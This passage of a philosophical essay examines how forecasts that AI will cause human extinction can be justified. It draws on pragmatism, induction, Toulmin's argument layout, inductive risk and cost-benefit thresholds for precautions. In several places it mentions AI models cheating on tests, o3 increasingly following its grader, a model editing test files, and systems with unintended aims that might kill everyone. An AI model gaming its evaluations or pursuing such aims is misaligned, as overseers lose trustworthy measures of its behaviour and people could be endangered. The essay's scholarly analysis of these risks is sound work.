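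The settled questions also concern only part of the extinction claim, because nearly all of those about AI are about what systems can do or how widely people use them. A superforecaster who was wrong about the olympiad should expect more capable systems than before and perhaps raise their estimate of extinction risk somewhat. But the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave a low overall probability mainly because they expected people to contain the damage, and no settled question in the tournament tested that expectation.

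The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely. Either answer would be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but would not show whether people can control it.

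## The pragmatist account: justification as successful inquiry

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, and no human will be able to score it if AI has killed everyone by that time. On the usual view, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact, but there is no fact yet to compare with a belief about 2100. Pragmatists think people can judge the belief sooner by examining the inquiry that produced it. They ask what doubt started the inquiry, how people tried to resolve that doubt, and whether those people would notice if they had gone wrong.

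Voros argues in *On the philosophical foundations of futures research* that researchers can't study the future, because it doesn't exist, so they study the ideas people hold about it now. But excellent research on people's ideas about AI could reveal very little about AI.

### Peirce on belief and truth

Peirce treats belief as a habit of action in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). In his example, a passenger on a horse-drawn tram wonders whether to pay with a nickel or five coppers. This small doubt ends when the passenger decides how to act. Peirce thought that all inquiry works like this, and that two beliefs differ only if they would lead people to act differently in some conceivable situation.

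By this standard, someone who says AI will certainly kill everyone by 2050 but pays into a pension that starts in 2060 may not believe it. The same payments make sense for someone who puts the chance at 10%, because they will probably live to draw the money. Peirce's idea, which Frank Ramsey drew on, is therefore close to the Bayesian one.

Peirce's test also identifies disputes that are only about words. He thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to argue over whether communion wine is really blood if they expect it to have the same effects. The dispute over whether AI or the terrorists who used it would be the "cause" of extinction may also be only about words. It is a real disagreement only if it affects what people would do, for example if one side would restrict AI and the other would only police terrorists.

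Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods get different results at first, but their results converge as the methods improve. He called the expectation that investigators will eventually agree a hope.

The superforecasters and AI experts who argued for months in 2022 did not come closer to agreeing. Peirce could reply that they hadn't investigated for long enough, or that they had mostly exchanged arguments. He held that no sound argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. That reply may well be right, but the hope of eventual agreement doesn't help anyone choose now between the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

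### Which questions to investigate first

Peirce's advice on how to run an inquiry is more useful here. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, scientists should usually test the quicker one first, even if it seems much less likely.

Suppose a model has started to cheat, and researchers have two possible causes to check. In this made-up example, a fault in the grader has a 10% chance of being the cause and takes 3 days to check, while a change in training has a 50% chance and takes 30 days. If the researchers stop once they find the cause, checking the grader first takes 30 days on average (3 + 0.9 × 30). Checking the training first takes 31.5 days (30 + 0.5 × 3), even though it is five times as likely to be the cause.

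Researchers also have to decide when to stop. Peirce's *Economy of Research* notes that each further gain in precision tends to take more effort and be worth less. He therefore recommended starting with the most rewarding study, continuing until another would be equally rewarding, and then dividing effort between them.

For the extinction claim, this favours questions such as whether more varied training makes models more likely to seek reward, or whether newer models help novices in a laboratory. Nobody knows how to test what a superintelligence would do with people. Researchers may therefore study only what is easy to test. Peirce's rule guards against this by weighing the value of an answer against the resources needed to get it, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about which answers are valuable. For example, Barnett and his co-authors think the good behaviour of present systems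 is informative, while Yudkowsky and Soares think we can learn little from it.

A good reason to investigate a hypothesis isn't necessarily a reason to believe it. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup builds on Peirce to distinguish deciding which hypotheses to pursue from deciding which to accept. Peirce compared proposing a hypothesis to adding a case to a court's list. The extinction claim and its denial both deserve investigation, but that doesn't establish either one.

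### Dewey on settled and unsettled situations

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), John Dewey replaced talk of truth with "warranted assertibility". For him, people may assert a claim when inquiry has resolved the unsettled situation that prompted it. One of his examples is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. The people inside don't know whether they will escape, but they know that the fire is somewhere and that the exits are in fixed places. They use these settled facts to work out what to do.

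Some facts about AI are settled in this sense. Højmark and colleagues can assert that the late version of o3 followed its grader more than the early version did, at least on their tests. But nobody can yet assert that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, or that it won't, because both claims are still in doubt. Dewey thought doubt belonged to the situation as well as to people's minds, so people could not resolve it by losing interest in the question.

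Dewey also allowed people to use a proposition as a tool before they were justified in asserting it. A safety team can sensibly suppose that a model is hostile and ask whether the safeguards would still hold, even if no one on the team believes that it is hostile.

Bertrand Russell objected that Dewey defined inquiry too broadly, as a way of transforming a situation. By that definition, a drill sergeant who turns recruits into a regiment is conducting an inquiry. The objection matters for AI because people can end a doubt by changing the world. If every government banned advanced AI and enforced the ban, the practical problem would be over. People could then assert that the ban had stopped advanced AI from being built, but they still wouldn't know whether AI would have killed them without it.

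### If extinction ended the inquiry

A theory that explains truth through inquiry has difficulty with claims about human extinction. If AI kills everyone in 2080, no human will be left to agree that the prediction of extinction was true, but it would be absurd to conclude that the prediction was not true.

Peirce had partly anticipated this. He wrote that if another race of investigators arose "after the extinction of our race", they would have to reach the same true opinion. His inquirers needn't be human, so they could presumably be the AI systems that caused human extinction. Nor does anyone have to investigate, because the true opinion is the one that investigation would produce if carried far enough. According to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018), Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could find the right method of inquiry.

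This saves the definition of truth, but it doesn't help people who need to know whether a belief is justified. Pragmatists trust inquiry largely because it lets people correct their mistakes. If people wrongly conclude that AI is safe and it kills them, they can't correct that mistake. Wrongly concluding that AI is dangerous is easier to survive, but the mistake may be no easier to detect if people respond by not building AI.

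In 1878, Peirce imagined a diamond that formed inside soft cotton and burned up before anything touched it. He thought that whether it had been hard was a question about how to arrange words, not a question of fact. By the same reasoning, if AI companies slowed down and humanity survived, there would be no fact about whether AI would otherwise have killed everyone. Peirce later changed his mind and accepted that the diamond had been hard, because it would have resisted scratching. Anyone who takes conditional warnings or reassurances about AI seriously needs this later view.

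### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, used the idea of self-correction to answer Hume. He agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, but he argued in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that people have nothing to lose by relying on induction, because it will succeed if any method can.

Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the frequency observed so far will continue, and to update that estimate with every new case. If 3 of the first 10 AI models cheat on a test, the estimate is 30%. If 180 of the first 1,000 do, it becomes 18%. If the frequency settles at some value *p* in the long run, then by definition, for any margin of error ε, there is some number of cases after which the observed frequency always stays within ε of *p*. Anyone who keeps following the rule will therefore eventually reach estimates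 within ε of *p* and stay there.

| Method | If the frequency settles down | If it never settles down |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds it eventually | Fails, as there is nothing to find |
| Any other method | May or may not find it | Fails, as there is nothing to find |

A fortune-teller might do better for a while. But if the fortune-teller kept being right, people who counted the successes would discover this by induction.

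The argument has two well-known weaknesses. It doesn't show how large *N* is, so people never know whether they have seen enough cases. It also supports too many rules. Someone who adds 20 percentage points to the observed frequency for the first million cases, and nothing after that, will also be right in the end.

The extinction claim is a bigger problem because it concerns one event. Reichenbach said people can treat a prediction about a single case as a kind of bet, and rate it using the frequency in the narrowest group for which they have reliable statistics. A doctor might rate a patient's chances using people of the same age with the same disease. That group is empty for AI systems more capable than people. Reichenbach allowed blind bets when nobody knows the frequency, expecting people to correct them as cases accumulate, but cases of human extinction cannot accumulate.

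He also thought it reasonable to act on such bets because a person makes many of them, and the successes and failures roughly match the ratings over time. Peirce had reached a similar conclusion by imagining a man who must draw one card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal misery. He can draw from a pack with 25 red cards and one black, or from a pack with 25 black cards and one red. He should obviously choose the first pack, but Peirce held that probability means nothing in a single case. Peirce answered that a logical person cares about an unlimited community, which will face many such draws.

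Extinction would cut that series short for humanity, so no later successes could make up for a bad bet. Most people would say the man should choose the redder pack even if he is the last person alive, which suggests the Bayesians are right to allow probabilities for single events. Reichenbach's method is still useful for the parts of the extinction claim that involve repeated cases, such as how often new models cheat.

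### James, Clifford and forced options

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. On this view, people may not choose what to believe when neither evidence nor long-run frequencies can settle a question. Clifford described a shipowner who suppresses his doubts about an old ship, sincerely convinces himself that it is safe, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

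The example fits a company that convinces itself its AI is safe before a profitable release. The rule applies equally to people who believe in catastrophe because their friends do, or because it makes their work seem important.

William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that avoiding error and finding truth are different aims, and that a person who cares only about avoiding error will miss some truths. He thought people may let their hopes and feelings decide a question when the evidence can't, but only if the choice is live, momentous and forced. A choice is live if both answers seem like real possibilities to the person choosing. A single chance to join a polar expedition is momentous. A choice is forced if there is no way to avoid making it. Choosing whether to go out with an umbrella or without it isn't forced, because one can stay at home.

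The choice between the extinction claim and its denial is live for many people and certainly momentous, but it isn't forced, because a person can hold a credence of 10% and accept neither. James could redescribe the choice as believing the claim or going without that belief, which leaves no third possibility. But the choice about any claim can be described this way, including the claim that the number of stars is even. His argument has force only if the consequences of suspending belief are as bad as those of disbelieving.

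People often have to make decisions about AI without having to believe a particular forecast. A legislature that puts off a decision lets companies continue in the meantime. But it can require safety tests because it thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster, without believing that disaster will happen, just as homeowners buy insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Clifford agreed, writing that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, partly because they get better evidence by acting. James's essay doesn't address the separate question of how large a possible loss must be to justify a precaution.

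Peirce came close to James's view in his drafts from 1902. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, he imagined a general who must take a certain position at once to win a vital battle but has no time to scout it. He concluded that the general should believe wholeheartedly that his army can take it. But if every other plan is sure to fail, the general could also order the attack while thinking it will probably fail.

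AI researchers can reason the same way. Those who think humanity will survive only if very capable AI can be reliably controlled have a good reason to work as though it can. But that doesn't give a company a reason to build a system that will be safe only if researchers find a reliable way to control it.

James's best examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers, because each passenger expects to be shot if they resist alone. If they all believed the others would join in, they would resist and win. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could also depend on each company expecting the others to keep it. Their confidence would then help the agreement work, though inspections would be a better basis for that confidence than hope.

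Belief in the extinction claim could lead to precautions that make the claim false. James's defence of self-fulfilling beliefs doesn't cover a belief that is useful because acting on it makes it false.

### Prediction in the inexact sciences

Forecasters at the research organisation RAND faced a practical version of these problems in the 1950s. Governments wanted advice about wars and technologies, but there were no scientific laws from which to derive it. Two RAND researchers, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, developed a theory of how to predict without such laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rescher describes him as a prominent representative of contemporary pragmatism.

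They were arguing against the covering-law model. On this model, an astronomer explains yesterday's eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and predicts the next one in the same way. If every prediction had to meet this standard, no one could justify a prediction about AI.

In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer and Rescher (1959) accepted that explanation and prediction share a structure in the exact sciences, but not in the inexact ones. The 1960 RAND edition counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. For example, a doctor may reliably predict that a patient will recover without being able to explain the illness. Aligica and Herritt (2009) explain in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* that Helmer thought forecasters could use "quasi-laws", rough generalisations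 with exceptions, much as physicists use laws. One quasi-law might be that companies usually release a dangerous product sooner if a rival is about to release one.

Aligica (2003), in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*, concludes that predictive arguments are evidential rather than demonstrative, meaning that they can make a conclusion more credible but can't prove it. It is therefore unreasonable for a critic to reject every forecast of catastrophe for lack of proof. Pessimists also overstate their case when they present extinction as a deduction from the nature of intelligence, as do optimists who deduce safety from the premise that AI is only mathematics.

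Aligica also argues that successful predictions depend to a surprising degree on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully put into words. Helmer and Rescher therefore wanted forecasters to use expert judgement systematically, along with simulations and games in which people act out a situation.

This is a reason to listen to people who work with AI every day, even if they can't fully explain their fears or their confidence. But a doctor's intuition deserves trust because the doctor has seen many patients recover or die. Engineers at an AI company have that kind of experience with present models but not with superintelligent ones, so their intuitions should carry more weight on what next year's model will do than on what happens in 2100. A famous employer doesn't make up for the missing experience. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, warns that research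 institutions can lend forecasts their authority without showing that the methods behind them are valid. Games that simulate an AI crisis have a similar limit. Players can find out how people might respond, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the imaginary AI can do.

### The extinction claim in Toulmin's layout

If predictive arguments offer evidence and not proof, people need a way to set them out that shows their weaknesses. Clardy (2021), in *What can we know about the future?*, recommends the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. Clardy also argues that futures studies can't produce knowledge, because knowledge requires truth as well as belief and a rationale. That seems too strict, since most people would say astronomers know asteroid 2024 YR4 will miss Earth in 2032. But a forecast can be justified whether or not it counts as knowledge.

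Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data that support it, and a "warrant", the general rule that connects the two. Backing supports that rule, a qualifier expresses how strong the conclusion is, and a rebuttal lists the conditions under which the conclusion would fail. The table shows Toulmin's example, an argument that a man named Harry is a British subject, beside one version of each side's argument about AI.

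| Part | Harry | AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | AI will not cause human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Training has given some models unintended aims, and models are improving fast | People have contained every harmful AI incident so far |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Systems with unintended aims will kill everyone once they are capable enough | People who can contain early failures can generally contain later ones |
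| Backing | The law on nationality | The argument that power helps with almost any goal | The history of engineers making other technologies safer |
| Qualifier | Presumably | From "possibly" to "almost certainly" | From "probably" to "almost certainly" |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were foreigners, or he has changed nationality | Unless training changes, safeguards hold, governments stop development or some people survive | Unless systems hide their faults, or the first serious failure is also the last |

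People who disagree about AI can accept most of the data in both columns. They mainly dispute the warrants, which both sides often leave unstated. Harry's warrant has excellent backing, because anyone can look up the law. The experiments on present models support the pessimist's data but hardly bear on the pessimist's warrant that unintended aims would be fatal in a capable enough system. To back that warrant, the pessimist relies on the argument about power, but Thorstad thinks its leading defenders have not established a strong enough version of it. The optimist's backing comes from technologies such as aircraft, which engineers made safer by studying crashes that left other people alive to investigate them.

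The scheme doesn't show how strong the qualifier should be. Toulmin thought each field has its own standards for backing. Lawyers, for example, cite statutes, while biologists cite observations. Research on the long-term future of AI has no settled standards, so two people could fill in the table identically and one could still choose "possibly" while the other chose "almost certainly". The last row is the most useful because it turns a vague disagreement into questions people can investigate, such as whether present models hide their faults.

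### Norms for AI safety research

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for AI safety research to fix the lack of settled standards.

| Principle | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code, data and models, unless there is a documented danger |
| Integrity | Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
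| Proportional claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports |
| Verification | Have an independent and hostile team try to replicate any major safety claim |
| Stewardship | Keep data and models available in stable versions |
| Organised scepticism | Publish attempts to break a result alongside it |
| Uncertainty | Keep an up-to-date register of what remains unknown |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation clearly and invite people to argue the other side |

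A claim must meet more requirements when more depends on it. Someone exploring an idea need only label it as conjecture, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple register of uncertainties. Someone whose claim will justify a government's decision or the release of a model should normally follow all eight principles. The extinction claim could therefore move from the lowest level of requirements to the highest if a minister began to rely on it, even if its wording stayed the same. A company's assurance that its model is safe to release would also belong at the highest level.

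Navaie tried the code on eight influential papers, scoring each paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored 0 on uncertainty, because none kept the kind of register the code requires, and all eight scored 0 on integrity. In a separate pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, so researchers do admit doubts, but in ordinary prose rather than in a register.

In the published scores, independent verification is between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups of papers, although Navaie writes that it, too, scored near zero in every group. Readers can catch this mistake only because Navaie published the scores, which is a small point in favour of the code, but the mistake also shows that a paper can be open to correction and still be wrong.

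Navaie aims only to make claims easier to check, and calls this "auditability rather than certification". Even so, a good procedure can make a conclusion more credible if it would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose that half of all safety claims are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones survive a hostile replication. A claim that survives is then 75% likely to be true. If the replicators can't examine the part most likely to be wrong, false claims will survive as often as true ones, and a surviving claim will still be only 50% likely to be true.

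By this test, the code could help a lot in justifying claims about present models. Another team can repeat the o3 experiment on a different model, as vigji did without finding the effect, and each attempt makes the original conclusion more or less credible. Criticism of a forecast for 2100, like criticism of Bell's rule, mostly tests the premises about today's systems, so surviving it should raise confidence in the forecast much less.

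Navaie compares the code to the standards for clinical trials, which make medical claims more reliable although no trial can cover every patient. But doctors learned which standards work by seeing what happened to patients. Nobody has yet shown that papers following Navaie's code are right more often. Navaie proposes to test this by comparing them with other papers, which could work for claims that someone can later replicate or refute.

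Under the code, researchers should also list what would show that they are wrong. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 20% could both do this and follow every other principle. Their readers would know what evidence to watch for, but not which of the two to believe in the meantime.

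## How the size of a possible loss changes the evidence required

A government can sometimes act without deciding which forecaster to believe. Because extinction would be so terrible, a cheap precaution against it may be worth taking whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%. It is less clear whether the size of a possible disaster affects only what people should do, or also what scientists should conclude and what anyone is justified in believing.

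### Rudner and the cost of a mistake

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how much evidence scientists need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this. Philosophers call the danger of harm from such mistakes inductive risk.

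Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same problem at an earlier stage, when scientists record their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and prepared slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. If pathologists count too few doubtful slides as cancer, dioxin looks safer than it is and regulation will be too weak, while counting too many will make regulation needlessly strict. One industry-sponsored re-examination led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

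People who test AI systems make similar choices. If a model edits a test file and nobody can tell whether it was cheating or repairing a fault, the testers still have to decide how to record the edit. Douglas wants scientists to weigh the consequences of getting such choices wrong openly, but also insists that values are not evidence. For example, the harm that a missed tumour could do is a good reason to look at the slide again, but it doesn't make cancer any more likely.

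### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be likely enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor to inoculate children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will mislead one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can make their own decision. A forecaster could similarly report a 3% chance of extinction and let ministers, insurers and companies decide what to do.

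Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who report a probability of 3% have accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%, and that accepting this hypothesis could also be a harmful mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that the objection was weighty and that his view didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability.

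Jeffrey seems right about belief, since a person can be 3% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But publishing that figure is an action, and the forecaster must decide whether it is solid enough to publish and whether to give a range instead. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

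Advisers who think about consequences should still not inflate their probability estimates to be on the safe side. A minister who receives an estimate of the risk of extinction will also consider how bad extinction would be, so inflating the estimate would count its severity twice.

### Whether stakes change what people know

*Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) describes a host who makes two nearly identical sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one without nuts, and remembers putting the nut-free one on the right. Most people would say the host knows which is which. Then a guest with a severe peanut allergy arrives. Some philosophers think the host no longer knows that the sandwich on the right is nut-free, and may no longer be justified in believing it, although the host's memory is as good as before. On this view, called pragmatic encroachment, a belief needs more evidence when a mistake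 would do serious harm, but people still aren't free to believe whatever would be useful or pleasant.

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment argue from the link between knowledge and action. Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* describes a case from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. You hear your partner's voice in the next room, so you know your partner is at home. Someone then offers you a bet. You get a piece of candy if your partner is at home and a thousand years of torture if not. If you know your partner is there, you can ignore the other possibility and should take the bet. You obviously shouldn't take it, so Weatherson concludes that you no longer know your partner is at home once the bet is offered.

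Evidentialists, who think justification depends only on evidence, reply that the bet changes only what you should do. Someone who is 99.99% sure that their partner is at home can stay just as sure and still refuse to risk torture for a piece of candy. This explains the case without making knowledge depend on the stakes.

Credences that rise and fall with the stakes can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 30% when a lot depends on the weather and 10% when little does. When the stakes are high, they will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. When the stakes drop, they will sell it back for 10 cents, losing 20 cents whether or not it rains. Gao thinks such shifts may still be reasonable for people with limited mental resources.

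The evidentialists are right at least about probability, because the fact that extinction would be terrible is no evidence that AI will cause it. If pragmatic encroachment is also right that knowledge requires more evidence when more is at stake, a minister needs very strong evidence to claim to know either that AI will cause extinction or that it won't. A minister who claims to know it will can ignore almost any harm from a ban, and one who claims to know it won't can leave extinction out of every plan.

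### When a precaution is worth its cost

If credences should not depend on the stakes, the stakes have to enter when people decide what to do. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster and *L* the loss it would cause. A protective measure costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*pL*. The measure is worthwhile if

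*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If the measure gives complete protection, *e* is 1 and the threshold is *C*/*L*. People already use this rule with weather forecasts. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, so it is worth buying when the forecast probability is above 10%.

Protection against AI would probably be partial. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and removes 20% of the risk of extinction, which would be a loss of 1,000 units. The measure is then worth its cost only if the probability of extinction is above 0.5%. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, so the measure would prevent an expected loss of 0.76 units by the first estimate and 6 units by the second. On these figures, the experts should support the measure and the superforecasters should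 oppose it, even though neither group thinks extinction is likely.

The table shows how the threshold changes if the cost stays at 1.

| Share of the risk removed | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The two medians lead to different decisions in only four of these twelve cases. Both groups should support the measure in six cases and oppose it in two, so people can often agree on a precaution while disagreeing about the risk.

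They may find it harder to agree on how well the precaution works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals to slow AI development until researchers know how to make it safer. It finds that a regulator can't guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline for ending the delay unless it knows the minimum progress that safety research can be relied on to make.

A measure may also create risks. A pause in one country, for instance, might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. If the measure adds a probability *r* of the same disaster, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*) + *r*/*e*. In the earlier example, an added risk of 0.1% doubles the threshold to 1%, and an added risk of more than 0.5% raises it above 3%, so neither group should support the measure. A measure that increases the overall risk isn't justified, however high the estimate of the danger.

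### Putting money on the loss

The loss figure of 1,000 was invented. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts instead from the value US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

Jones then assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade or so is 1%, that enough spending could remove half of it, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, even if future generations count for nothing. If people could remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure falls to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third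 of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to eliminate the risk, even on the very low estimates they attribute to Yann LeCun. But no known measure would eliminate the risk entirely.

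These calculations are a good reply to anyone who thinks a 1% risk is too small to matter. They are weaker evidence for any particular budget, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Any benefits that a precaution delays also count against it. Jones notes that in earlier work, fairly large risks from AI turned out to be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

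The threshold formula minimises the average loss, but some people care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of daily warnings about a rare hazard. Accepting false alarms on about 8% of safe days minimised average losses, but limiting losses in the worst months meant accepting them on about 23%. People who especially want to avoid extinction could similarly accept more false alarms than the formula implies.

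An even more cautious person could ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general rule because it means treating nature as a malicious opponent. It also provides no way to choose between options if all of them could lead to extinction.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to public debate in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about extinction from AI as fearmongering. Price objects that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty that so large a danger requires. He doesn't argue that the warnings are correct.

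One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned that the cold made it too dangerous to launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency thought the risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a far stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

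People remember the *Challenger* warning because it was right, whereas false alarms rarely lead to inquiries. The comparison with aviation is also loose, because it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI. Airlines could make flying safer by cancelling more flights, but passengers accept some risk in order to travel. Price is right that less evidence is needed to justify a precaution when the possible loss is larger, but the amount needed also depends on what people give up for the precaution and how well it works.

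His argument is most convincing when applied to research, because the resources research uses are small compared with the loss from extinction. Jeffrey made a similar calculation about inquiry in general, and found that people should look for knowledge even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, if it is valuable enough compared with the effort of looking. People give up much more by banning a technology than by studying it, so an argument that justifies research may be far too weak to justify a ban.

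### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

If a larger possible loss always lowers the amount of evidence required, a large enough loss seems to make evidence unnecessary. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the reward for belief is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in arguments about AI. Some people think extinction would be almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life, and conclude that preventing it should always be everyone's top priority.

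If a possible loss is infinite, any chance of preventing it justifies any measure with finite drawbacks, however weak the evidence. But the same reasoning supports opposite policies. Banning AI might save humanity, and humanity might need AI to survive another disaster. If both possibilities carry infinite weight, the calculation can't favour either policy.

Philosophers call a finite version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $10, and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, the stranger only has to promise more than $10 trillion for the exchange to look worthwhile. A way of reasoning is flawed if it lets people win an argument just by naming a bigger number.

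Price calls this a reasonable objection, but thinks it isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for someone who accepts 0.38% or 3%, since at those levels even Jones's calculation, which counts only people alive today, can justify substantial spending. But it doesn't answer Thorstad, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%. At that probability, a measure that costs 1 unit and removes 20% of the risk is worthwhile only if the loss is above 25 million units, not 1,000. Anyone who gets a loss that large by counting trillions of possible future people is relying on its size in much the same way as the mugger.

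### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify would restrict both the companies and their users, and it would owe them a better reason than a forecaster's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions.

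Price instead argues that people who want to dismiss the danger need a very strong case, because wrongly dismissing it could be fatal for everyone. Emergency rooms offer a precedent for this position. Douglas points out that they treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, to miss as few real ones as possible. Courts offer a precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's rule suits a decision about whether to examine a danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor's suits a decision about whether to take away someone's liberty.

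But a state that does nothing is also making a choice. If AI companies are endangering everyone, they are doing so without most people's consent, and a government that lets them continue is relying on the belief that the danger is small, which reasonable people can also reject. The principle seems to favour inaction only because it counts the freedom lost through regulation and not the lives that might be lost without it.

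Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that states permit many activities without certifying that they are safe, and that anyone could block any invention if imagining a disaster were enough. This is a good reply when little evidence supports a warning, and it justifies demanding more evidence for a ban than for a rule that companies must report accidents. But it doesn't show that all restrictions have to wait until reasonable people agree. Reasonable people also disagreed about how to respond to COVID-19, and governments had to act before anyone could settle the argument.

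Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are attractive, but the second condition would rule out pure insurance, such as a lifeboat, which is a waste of money on a ship with a negligible chance of sinking. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

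The blog worldspiritsockpuppet observes that people already act on subjective guesses about unrepeatable events. For example, investors factor a company's chance of bankruptcy into its share price, even though the company can't go bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure the frequency. This shows that such guesses can be useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy, because investors risk their own money while a government imposes its guess on everyone.

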